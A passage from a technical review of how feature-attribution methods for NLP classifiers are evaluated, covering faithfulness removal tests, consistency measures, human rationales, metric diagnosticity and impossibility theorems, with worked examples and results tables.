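For the film-review sentence, this is 2(0.98 − 0.50) = 0.96. As long as the blank input always gives 0.50, the sum determines the confidence exactly. But a method that put the whole 0.48 on "a" would have the same sum, so the property only checks the total of the scores, not whether they are on the right words.

The CNN results fit this explanation. Gradient times input with mean aggregation did badly on most properties, yet it had the smallest confidence error on Movie Reviews (0.071, against 0.085 for Shapley sampling) and on the tweets (0.135 against 0.148). In a network as simple as this CNN, its attribution scores add up to roughly the output.

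### Faithfulness

The removal test masks from 0% to 100% of each text's tokens in steps of 10%, starting with those that have the highest attribution scores, and measures the model's F1 score at each step. The result is the area under the curve of F1 against the share of tokens masked. A smaller area indicates a better ranking, because F1 falls earlier when the most important tokens are masked first.

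Suppose F1 is 0.90 on complete texts, 0.50 with 10% masked, and 0.35 with 20% or more masked. With F1 as a fraction and the masked share in percent, the area under the curve is 7 + 4.25 + 28 = 39.25. A steady decline from 0.90 to 0.35 over the full range would give 62.5.

The published formula uses the drop in performance, so a larger area would be better. But the results table marks lower as better, and its figures are consistent with that. On e-SNLI, gradient times input with the L2 norm has an area of 37.05 for BERT, compared with 56.05 for random scores. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for comparing attribution methods, adopts the measure and also marks lower as better.

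Like other removal tests, this one can produce texts unlike the training data. The area also depends on the model's initial performance. On Movie Reviews, every method has a smaller area on the LSTM (36 to 46) than the best method has on BERT (49), probably because the LSTM's F1 is only 0.57 before anything is removed. The measure can rank methods on one model, but comparing the faithfulness of explanations between models requires a correction for initial performance.

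### Consistency with the model's activations

Atanasova and colleagues expect two models to have similar explanations when the models' activations are similar. Matching predictions aren't enough, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons.

**Rationale consistency** uses one text and two models of the same architecture. If $M_s(x)$ and $M_p(x)$ are the models' activations, $\phi^s(x)$ and $\phi^p(x)$ the explanations, and $D$ the absolute difference between them, the score is

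$$\rho\Big(D\big(M_s(x), M_p(x)\big),\; D\big(\phi^s(x), \phi^p(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over many such comparisons. Some of the models are untrained, much as in the randomisation tests, so that some pairs are certain to differ a lot.

**Dataset consistency** uses one model and two texts:

$$\rho\Big(D\big(M(x_i), M(x_j)\big),\; D\big(\phi(x_i), \phi(x_j)\big)\Big).$$

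For each dataset, Atanasova and colleagues took the 2,000 pairs of texts with the most words in common and sampled 2,000 of the remaining pairs. Higher scores are better for both properties.

Suppose four pairs have activation distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and explanation distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.40. The two distances rank the pairs in the same order except that the middle two are swapped, so $\rho = 1 - 6 \times 2/(4 \times 15) = 0.8$.

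This rank correlation is computed over pairs of models or pairs of texts, and it checks an attribution method against a measurement of the model. Errors in a second attribution method therefore can't affect the result, as they can in the kind of rank correlation that Neely and colleagues rejected, which compares two methods' rankings of the tokens.

The standard is crude, though, because it reduces the activations to a single distance. If the experimenter subtracts activations unit by unit, two networks that do the same calculation with their units in a different order will seem far apart. Averaging the activations first can make networks that work differently seem close, and it also allows a trivial attribution to get a perfect score. If an attribution gave the first token the network's average activation and every other token zero, its distances would match the activation distances exactly,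 and $\rho$ would be 1 on both properties, although the scores don't show which words mattered.

Dataset consistency is also difficult to measure because the two texts contain different words. Subtracting the scores position by position compares the third word of one text with the third word of the other. "A gorgeous movie" and "this movie is gorgeous" would then have quite different explanations even if "gorgeous" determined both predictions.

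Something other than the model's reasoning can affect rationale consistency. On Movie Reviews with the CNN, random scores reached 0.426, while the best method reached 0.585. Random scores contain no information about the model, so both distances must depend on some common factor, possibly the length of the review.

### Which methods did best

Atanasova and colleagues scaled each of the five measures to between 0 and 1 and averaged them. A gradient method with the L2 norm came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset and second to LIME in the other two. The table shows BERT's results on the tweets. The confidence errors come from the version with repeated examples.

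| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | Confidence error (lower) | Area under curve (lower) | Rationale consistency (higher) | Dataset consistency (higher) | Combined (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.774 | 0.252 | 37.04 | 0.292 | 0.247 | 0.754 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.716 | 0.169 | 52.99 | 0.259 | 0.308 | 0.667 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.710 | 0.247 | 52.23 | 0.255 | 0.235 | 0.556 |
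| LIME | 0.745 | 0.232 | 42.17 | 0.110 | 0.413 | 0.553 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.620 | 0.237 | 55.52 | −0.010 | 0.193 | 0.307 |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.260 | 56.45 | 0.003 | 0.121 | 0.185 |

Shapley sampling and LIME have the smallest confidence errors, and gradient times input with the L2 norm has the best agreement and faithfulness. It also needs far less computation. On e-SNLI with BERT, Shapley sampling took about 330 times as many operations.

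Taking the mean hurts gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation but not the plain gradient, although the smoothing that Atanasova and colleagues suspect should affect all three. BERT has none of the units that Guided Backpropagation modifies, so Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient should give the same results on it. With the L2 norm, they do have the same agreement (0.615) and area (38.01) on e-SNLI. With the mean, agreement is 0.614 for the plain gradient and 0.340 for Guided Backpropagation. This is probably because software for the plain gradient, including Captum by default, takes absolute values before averaging. The mean is then a rescaled L1 norm, and positive and negative values can't cancel.

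The ranking of methods varies, and Neely and colleagues (2022) describe the results as largely dependent on the model and task. For example, LIME is the best method for BERT on e-SNLI (0.809) but scores below the random baseline for the LSTM on Movie Reviews (0.233 against 0.343).

### Problems with averaging the five

The combined score is hardest to interpret for BERT on Movie Reviews, where random attributions score 0.517. That is higher than Shapley sampling, leave-one-out, and the mean versions of gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation.

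| Method | Agreement (higher is better) | Confidence error (lower) | Area under curve (lower) | Rationale consistency (higher) | Dataset consistency (higher) | Combined (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.188 | 0.195 | 49.05 | 0.405 | −0.043 | 0.687 |
| LIME | 0.127 | 0.184 | 59.04 | 0.269 | 0.236 | 0.604 |
| Random | 0.079 | 0.160 | 49.26 | −0.035 | 0.127 | 0.517 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.168 | 0.120 | 65.84 | 0.234 | 0.078 | 0.481 |
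| Leave-one-out | 0.091 | 0.196 | 69.00 | 0.341 | 0.003 | 0.323 |

Shapley sampling beats random scores on three of the five properties but has a lower average than they do. The gradient has the best average, 0.687, and its lead comes from agreement with people and rationale consistency. This average is not evidence of faithfulness, because the gradient's faithfulness is practically the same as that of random scores. Its area also has a standard deviation of about 9 over the five models.

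Some of this may be due to the set-up. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so it can't process an average review in full, and the test set contains only 199 reviews. The tables also give only one random figure per dataset for confidence and faithfulness, even though the three architectures differ, so those figures may not describe BERT.

Averaging the five properties mixes plausibility with faithfulness, and a larger test set wouldn't fix that. Suppose two methods both score 0.5 on three properties. One scores 0.9 on agreement and 0.3 on faithfulness, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.9. Both average 0.54. If the classifier labels reviews by the word "movie", a developer needs the method that exposes this, but the equal averages give no reason to choose it, and the agreement property penalises a method for highlighting "movie". Atanasova and colleagues warn that agreement and faithfulness are separate,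 since they found that models that score high on one don't necessarily score high on the other.

The five properties are more useful when reported separately, as they are in the paper. The trick of putting one number on the first token can satisfy the confidence test or the consistency tests, but would normally fail the agreement and faithfulness tests. Dhaini and colleagues also report their measures separately. On Movie Reviews with a multilingual version of RoBERTa, they found that DeepLIFT did best on faithfulness, SHAP on plausibility and Integrated Gradients on simplicity. DeepLIFT's lead was clearest on the soft removal scores, but Huang and Chan showed that these can favour a method merely for giving larger scores.

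### How human rationales do on removal tests

Human rationales would be a sensible reference for faithfulness if models relied on the words that people mark. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) tested this in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* by treating human rationales as if an attribution method had produced them. They computed the rationales' sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six datasets with logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa.

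Human rationales often scored poorly. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, their comprehensiveness was about 0.3 to 0.5. Their sufficiency was worse with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets.

When a model's confidence drops on the words people marked as a rationale, the annotators may have left out something necessary. For the claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, a rationale omitted the album's title, and the model's confidence collapsed when it had only the marked words. The model can also be at fault. For a sentence pair in which a man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying down" in the other, people marked "sits" and "laying". Those words reasonably explain the contradiction, but the model did not make the same prediction from them alone.

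The scores themselves can mislead as well. One dataset consists of comments by Wikipedia editors, and annotators marked the personal attacks. A harmless comment has nothing to mark, so its rationale is empty. Because the model predicts "no attack" for an empty input anyway, one such rationale got a nearly perfect sufficiency of 0.971 and a comprehensiveness of 0. (Carton and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, so higher is better.) They correct for this with the model's confidence on an empty input, $p(\emptyset)$. Leaving aside the limits that keep each score between 0 and 1, the corrected scores for a rationale $r$ are

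$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{p(r) - p(\emptyset)}{p(x) - p(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus r)}{p(x) - p(\emptyset)}.$$

An empty rationale now gets 0 for both. The sufficiency formula is the same as the normalised retention in *ICE*.

Carton and colleagues also measured accuracy on the rationales alone, using one model trained on full texts and another trained on rationales. On four of the six datasets, at least one of these models was more accurate on rationales than the ordinary model was on full texts. The gain from training on rationales was largest on e-SNLI, so the poor sufficiency there probably came partly from testing the model on a kind of input it hadn't been trained on. But the result may overstate the quality of the human rationales. In e-SNLI, annotators marked close to 40% of the tokens in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral pairs,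 so a model trained on rationales could learn something about the label from their length.

To find out what is in a rationale, they removed random words from it, a few more each time, and observed how quickly the two scores fell.

| Content of the rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Few words, each informative | Falls fast | Falls fast |
| Several words with the same evidence | Falls slowly | Falls fast |
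| Many irrelevant words | Falls slowly | Falls slowly |
| Words that work only together | Falls fast | Falls slowly |

Human rationales for film reviews and Wikipedia comments mostly fitted the pattern for repeated evidence. Rationales for reading-comprehension questions that require several sentences fitted the pattern for words that work only together. An attribution that picks one of several equivalent adjectives can be faithful and still score lower on agreement with human rationales, because people marked all of them.

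Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales may not simply serve as a gold standard. *ICE* reports a near-zero correlation between overlap with human rationales and win rate, which supports this conclusion. Agreement with human rationales is still a useful measure for a designer who wants explanations that readers will accept.

### Explanations made of word pairs and phrases

A list of token scores is a poor format for explaining a task that compares two texts, since it can't show that a word in one text matters because of a word in the other. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) compared three formats: single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, and pairs of spans (phrases) with one from each text. They produced each format with Shapley values, attention and gradient-based methods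 related to Integrated Gradients. They tested BERT and BART, a Transformer with both an encoder and a decoder, on SNLI and FEVER, which gives 12 comparisons between the formats.

Confidence indication and the two consistency properties are absent from this framework, which keeps faithfulness and agreement and adds two others.

- **Simulatability** measures whether explanations help a second model predict the first model's outputs. The score is the second model's F1 with explanations minus its F1 without them.
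- **Complexity** is the entropy of the scores, so a lower value means a simpler explanation.

A single pair of spans can contain many tokens, so comparing the top three items of each format would be unfair. Sun and colleagues count the distinct tokens in the top span pairs and give the other formats the same number of tokens. For example, if the top span pairs cover nine tokens, the token explanation consists of its top nine tokens.

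Comprehensiveness is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is masked. Single tokens did best on it in seven comparisons and token pairs in five. Span pairs never came first, presumably because words such as "a" and "in" that happen to be inside the phrase count toward the limit on explanation length. For sufficiency, span pairs were best in seven comparisons and single tokens in three. (One formula in the paper counts unchanged predictions, but the figures treat a low sufficiency score as good.) On FEVER, however, pairs of tokens or spans did not reliably beat random selections.

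Sun and colleagues tested attention using the most important head in the last layer. For single tokens on BERT, it had the best comprehensiveness of the three techniques. Across all formats, attention and Shapley values did better on comprehensiveness than the gradient-based technique. As in *ICE*, attention's low rank correlation with other methods would have been a poor reason to reject it.

Span pairs agreed with human annotations better than single tokens did, but the random baselines are needed to interpret this difference. The table shows mean average precision over tokens, in percent, for BERT.

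| Format | SNLI: Shapley, attention, gradients | SNLI: random | FEVER: Shapley, attention, gradients | FEVER: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Span pairs | 75.6, 78.3, 76.5 | 77.0 | 67.0, 68.7, 72.2 | 67.5 |
| Token pairs | 74.9, 79.6, 73.2 | 75.0 | 66.9, 67.3, 70.5 | 65.9 |
| Single tokens | 75.5, 77.6, 70.7 | 76.3 | 58.1, 56.9, 61.1 | 63.1 |

Across both models and datasets, single-token explanations scored below their random baseline in 10 of 12 cases. On FEVER, even random span pairs agreed with people better than the best single-token explanation did. Much of the span pairs' advantage therefore comes from their format rather than from the attribution method. The FEVER answer key also favours pairs, because its tokens come from annotated pairs.

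Span pairs were best for simulatability in nine of the 12 comparisons and raised the second model's F1 by up to 7.9 points. Sun and colleagues seem too optimistic when they argue that highlights can't give away the predicted label because they add no new text. The second model also receives the explanations at test time, and Hsia and colleagues showed that the selected words alone can reveal a label if they are typical of it.

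Sun and colleagues describe a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with people, and call for methods that combine the strengths of the formats. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, further concludes that faithfulness and plausibility should be evaluated separately.

The thesis also includes a later framework that tests more specifically whether highlights can show which part of a supplied text a language model used for its answer. In one example, the text gives "Accra" as the answer, while the answer in the model's stored knowledge is "Havana". If the model answers "Accra", it must have taken the answer from the text, so a good attribution should highlight that word. Across four datasets and five models, gradient-based methods did this poorly. A new method, MechLight, which traces the signal of a particular attention head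 back to the input, did best in most cases. All the methods were sensitive to the text's length and the answer's position. The thesis concludes that highlighted tokens can score well on faithfulness and still be a poor guide to which part of the text the model used.

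## Whether the tests agree, and how a test can itself be tested

Different tests have favoured different attribution methods. Tests using shortcuts planted in BERT favoured the L2 norm of the gradient, which Bastings and colleagues say others had judged too simplistic. The comprehensiveness test usually favours LIME. On stitched documents, the L2 norm of an LSTM's gradient did about as well as picking a random word. Some of this variation comes from differences in models and datasets, so the most useful comparisons apply several tests to the same attributions of the same model.

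### Several tests on one model

Yin and colleagues scored six attribution methods and a random baseline for BERT on SST-2 by comprehensiveness, sensitivity (how small a shift in the top tokens' embeddings changes the predicted label) and stability (how little the token ranking changes when synonyms replace a few words). Kendall's tau between two tests' orderings of the six methods measures how far those tests agree.

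| Pair of tests | Tau |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sensitivity | 0.20 |
| Comprehensiveness and stability | −0.20 |
| Sensitivity and stability | 0.60 |

Tau has a standard deviation of about 0.36 for two random orderings of six methods, so none of these values is clearly different from zero. However, all three tests rank random scores last, so they agree that the methods are better than noise, though not on which method is best.

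Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on the tweets are similarly mixed. Their removal test and their comparison with human rationales rank five of the methods in almost the same order (tau = 0.8), but the removal test and confidence indication tend to rank them in opposite orders (tau = −0.4).

The same test can also rank methods differently when the model changes. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) measured monotonicity, which checks whether features with higher scores matter more to the output. The plain gradient had the best monotonicity of three methods on a function with a known formula (0.99) and the worst on a news-topic classifier (0.00). On the classifier, gradient times input had the best monotonicity, but Integrated Gradients did best on effective complexity, which counts how many top-scored features are enough to preserve the prediction.

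*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It applies 13 attribution methods and 17 metrics to eight datasets and four models that process a document's text, layout and image together. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with one another, while monotonicity and one version of infidelity were unreliable. Occlusion was the most faithful method overall, but it works by removing parts of the input, which gives it the usual advantage on metrics that do the same. This shared procedure may also partly explain why the metrics agree.

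None of these comparisons includes rank correlation between attribution methods, so they can't show whether a method that agrees with the others also does well on diagnostic tests. Zafar and colleagues came closest, since they ran a removal test and compared attributions on the same classifiers, but they measured the overlap between top tokens, not the correlation between full rankings.

### Diagnosticity

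*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example of two removal tests that conflict. A CNN classified the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". One test measures the share of tokens that must be removed before the label changes, and it ranked LIME's explanation best of four and leave-one-out's worst. The other test, sufficiency, ranked leave-one-out first and LIME last.

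To decide which metric to trust, they proposed measuring how often a metric prefers the more faithful of two explanations. If $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score, the diagnosticity of $F$ is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so they used pairs in which one very probably is.

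1. Pick a text at random and one of six attribution variants: LIME, leave-one-out, or the gradient or Integrated Gradients combined by the mean or the L2 norm.
2. Compute the attribution for the text.
3. Give every token in the same text a random score between 0 and 1.
4. Apply the metric to both sets of scores, and count a success if it prefers the real attribution.

They collected 8,000 pairs for each combination of model (BERT or a CNN) and dataset (SST, IMDb or AG News). The table gives the average percentage of successes and the average number of times each metric must run the model.

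| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7 | 75.5 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6 | 75.1 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (correlation of scores with confidence as tokens return) | 73.3 | 74.9 | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with confidence after removal | 66.9 | 71.0 | 87 |
| Share of tokens removed before the label changes | 67.6 | 64.0 | 39 |
| Whether removing the top token changes the label | 8.1 | 10.5 | 1 |

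Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Monotonicity is nearly as diagnostic, but it runs the model once per token.

The last row is far below chance mainly because ties count as failures. Removing one token rarely changes the label, so the real and random attributions usually get the same score. If ties counted as half a success, the BERT figure could be as high as 0.081 + 0.919/2 = 0.54. This metric is therefore of little use for a single text, but it could still rank methods over thousands of texts, where a small average advantage becomes visible.

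A metric may also score higher on diagnosticity because it resembles the attribution methods in the sample. All six metrics remove words, and so do LIME and leave-one-out. A sample of only gradient methods might have produced a different ranking.

### When random scores are the better explanation

Chan and colleagues consider real attributions "highly likely" to be more faithful than random ones, because real attributions use information about the model. They prove that if this is true with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ for every pair, the measured diagnosticity is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. The proof doesn't show that $\varepsilon$ is small. An attribution method can use information about a model and still rank tokens badly. Basu and Chakraborty found that attributions sometimes did worse than random rationales.

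A simple model shows how much this matters. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which the real attribution is in fact more faithful, and suppose the metric identifies the better explanation with probability $D$ in every pair. The measured diagnosticity is then

$$M = qD + (1-q)(1-D).$$

With $D = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, $M$ is 0.74. A weaker metric with $D = 0.74$ would have the same $M$ if every real attribution were better than random. With $q = 0.5$, every metric has an $M$ of 0.5, whatever its $D$. With $q = 0.4$, the metric with $D = 0.9$ has an $M$ of 0.42 and looks worse than guessing.

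This makes the results of Zhao and Aletras hard to interpret. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, they measured the diagnosticity of normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency and of the soft versions, which set part of each embedding to zero. They computed attributions with attention, attention scaled by its gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

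| Metric | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.409 | 0.416 | 0.315 | 0.434 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.431 | 0.649 | 0.628 | 0.406 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.384 | 0.385 | 0.344 | 0.282 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.467 | 0.294 | 0.560 | 0.527 | 0.462 |

Chan and colleagues had measured 0.75 for comprehensiveness with BERT on SST, compared with 0.41 here. The different attribution methods may explain much of the gap. The formulas also differ. The normalised scores treat a rise in confidence as no change, which can create ties, and ties again count as failures.

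Zhao and Aletras conclude that the soft metrics are better at identifying faithful explanations. That follows only if most of the attributions were better than random. If most were worse, a metric that ranked them above random 39% of the time would be more accurate than one that did so 53% of the time. The soft metrics also depend on the size of a method's attribution scores, as Huang and Chan showed, so they may separate real attributions from random ones for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

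In one of their examples, a medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, a random selection of tokens had slightly higher comprehensiveness than DeepLIFT's top 20% (0.853 against 0.813). DeepLIFT's selection included several copies of the drug's name and of words such as "from" and "in", while the random selection was more varied. The random words may have influenced the model's prediction more, in which case the metric ranked the two selections correctly, or removing a wider variety of words may just have done more damage to the text.

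On SST and AG News, the diagnosticity of the ordinary metrics also depended on the length of the rationale, rising at first and then falling as the rationale grew. A long random rationale contains much of the evidence by chance, so it is harder to outscore.

Chan and colleagues suggest using a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose explanations are faithful by construction. Zheng and colleagues add noise to an attribution in steps, but this doesn't fully avoid the problem, because noise makes an explanation worse only if it was better than noise to begin with.

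### Editing a model so that the reason is known

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replace the random explanation with one that is faithful to a different model. They test metrics for explanations that a language model writes in words, and random text would be too easy to reject.

Suppose an experimenter edits one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer, then asks both, "Is Rihanna a singer?" Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is then faithful only to the first copy. For that copy, a good metric should give this explanation a better score than the explanation that she is a lawyer. A correct preference counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a wrong preference as 0, so random scoring averages 0.5.

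They ran this test, which they call causal diagnosticity, on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the main experiments, they made the edits by adding the new fact to the prompt. The table shows three of the metrics, with the figure for Qwen first in each cell. Filler Tokens replaces the written reasoning with dots and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer drops. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short and also measures the drop in confidence. Simulatability tests whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer.

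| Task | Filler Tokens | Early Answering | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.828, 0.893 | 0.756, 0.838 | 0.501, 0.507 |
| Completing analogies | 0.561, 0.810 | 0.534, 0.859 | 0.501, 0.501 |
| Counting objects | 0.630, 0.843 | 0.566, 0.724 | 0.499, 0.500 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.682, 0.585 | 0.468, 0.435 | 0.502, 0.512 |

The best metric varied with the task and model, but Filler Tokens was the most reliable overall and scored significantly above 0.5 in all eight cases. This revises Zaman and Srivastava's conclusion that all the metrics they tested often fail to beat a random baseline.

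Part of the revision comes from the treatment of ties. The earlier version counted them as failures, which gave Simulatability a score of 0.013 for Qwen on fact-checking, compared with 0.501 now. Ties can't explain why Filler Tokens rose from 0.280 to 0.893 for Gemma on the same task, because continuous scores rarely tie. A likely cause is how the metric treats rises in confidence. The published version counts only falls as evidence of faithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava report that using the absolute change gives significantly different results.

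The answer key is reliable only if the edits worked, so the researchers tested whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so in fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because they had already learned the real capital cities. The researchers therefore regard the analogy results as unreliable.

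The experimenters also wrote the explanations in the main experiments themselves, to match the edits. A metric could do well by detecting whether an explanation agrees with the fact in the prompt, which is easier than detecting how the model reached its answer.

The same design can be used for token scores, although the ranking of these metrics doesn't carry over. If two classifiers were trained on Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, each relying on the articles in a different half of each review, an attribution that is right for one would be wrong for the other. Telling the two attributions apart is harder than rejecting noise, and closer to a developer's choice between LIME and Integrated Gradients. Continuous scores probably have an advantage here too. On fact-checking with Qwen, Filler Tokens scored 0.500 when it recorded only whether the answer changed and 0.828 when it measured the fall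 in confidence. Chan and colleagues likewise found that metrics based on label changes were less diagnostic than those based on probabilities.

### What some attributions cannot reveal

Even a good general metric may not show whether an attribution can answer a particular question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large group of methods can do no better than guessing on some common questions.

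The theorem applies to methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. For completeness, the reference output may be an average over many reference inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its actual value while the others stay fixed. There are two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and the user has to choose between them from the attribution alone. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct choice over all models with the first behaviour. Sensitivity is the same for the second behaviour. Whatever rule the user follows,

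$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The proof makes two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around its actual value, and some reference inputs must have values outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either candidate behaviour near the input with any continuous function made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

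A one-feature example shows why the theorem holds. The input is 1, the reference is 0, and both models interpolate linearly between the points in the table.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Output at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Complete attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at 1 | 1 | −1 |

Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so both models get a score of 1. But a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, so the plain gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always use the gradient to determine whether a model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature.

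The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that every attribution of a trained network is useless. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance. For a family of simple polynomial models, a complete and linear attribution had the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. They then trained neural networks on tabular data and images, but not text, and tested whether attributions could show if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on both questions. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

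A similar ambiguity can arise with words. Suppose three classifiers all give "The acting is superb and moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and 0.30 when both adjectives are removed.

| | Either adjective is enough | Each adjective adds half | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with one adjective | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Shapley value of each adjective | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
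| Fall when "superb" is missing | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The Shapley values are correct for all three classifiers, but a user can't learn from them what would happen if "superb" were removed. Leave-one-out measures that effect exactly, although it usually handles redundant words poorly.

### Testing an attribution on one question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task before choosing a method. Calling an attribution faithful leaves open whether its scores should predict the effect of a small change to the input, of removing one word or of removing several. Once the question is specific, the experimenter can answer it by running the model and check the attribution against the result.

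In their experiments, they made 20 copies of each input and varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. If the average output was higher for the increases than for the decreases, the correct answer was that increasing the feature raises the output. They then checked how often the attribution score matched this answer, using many thresholds for counting a score as positive. This test doesn't need a second attribution method, human annotators or an assumption that real attributions beat random ones.

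A developer who suspects that a film-review classifier relies on the word "movie" could do the same with text by replacing "movie" with "film" in several hundred reviews and recording how the output changes. An attribution method would pass if it gave "movie" high scores in the reviews where the replacement had a large effect and low scores in the others. The attribution adds little here because the replacements have already tested the developer's suspicion. It is more useful when the developer has no suspicion yet and needs to know which of several thousand words to try replacing first.
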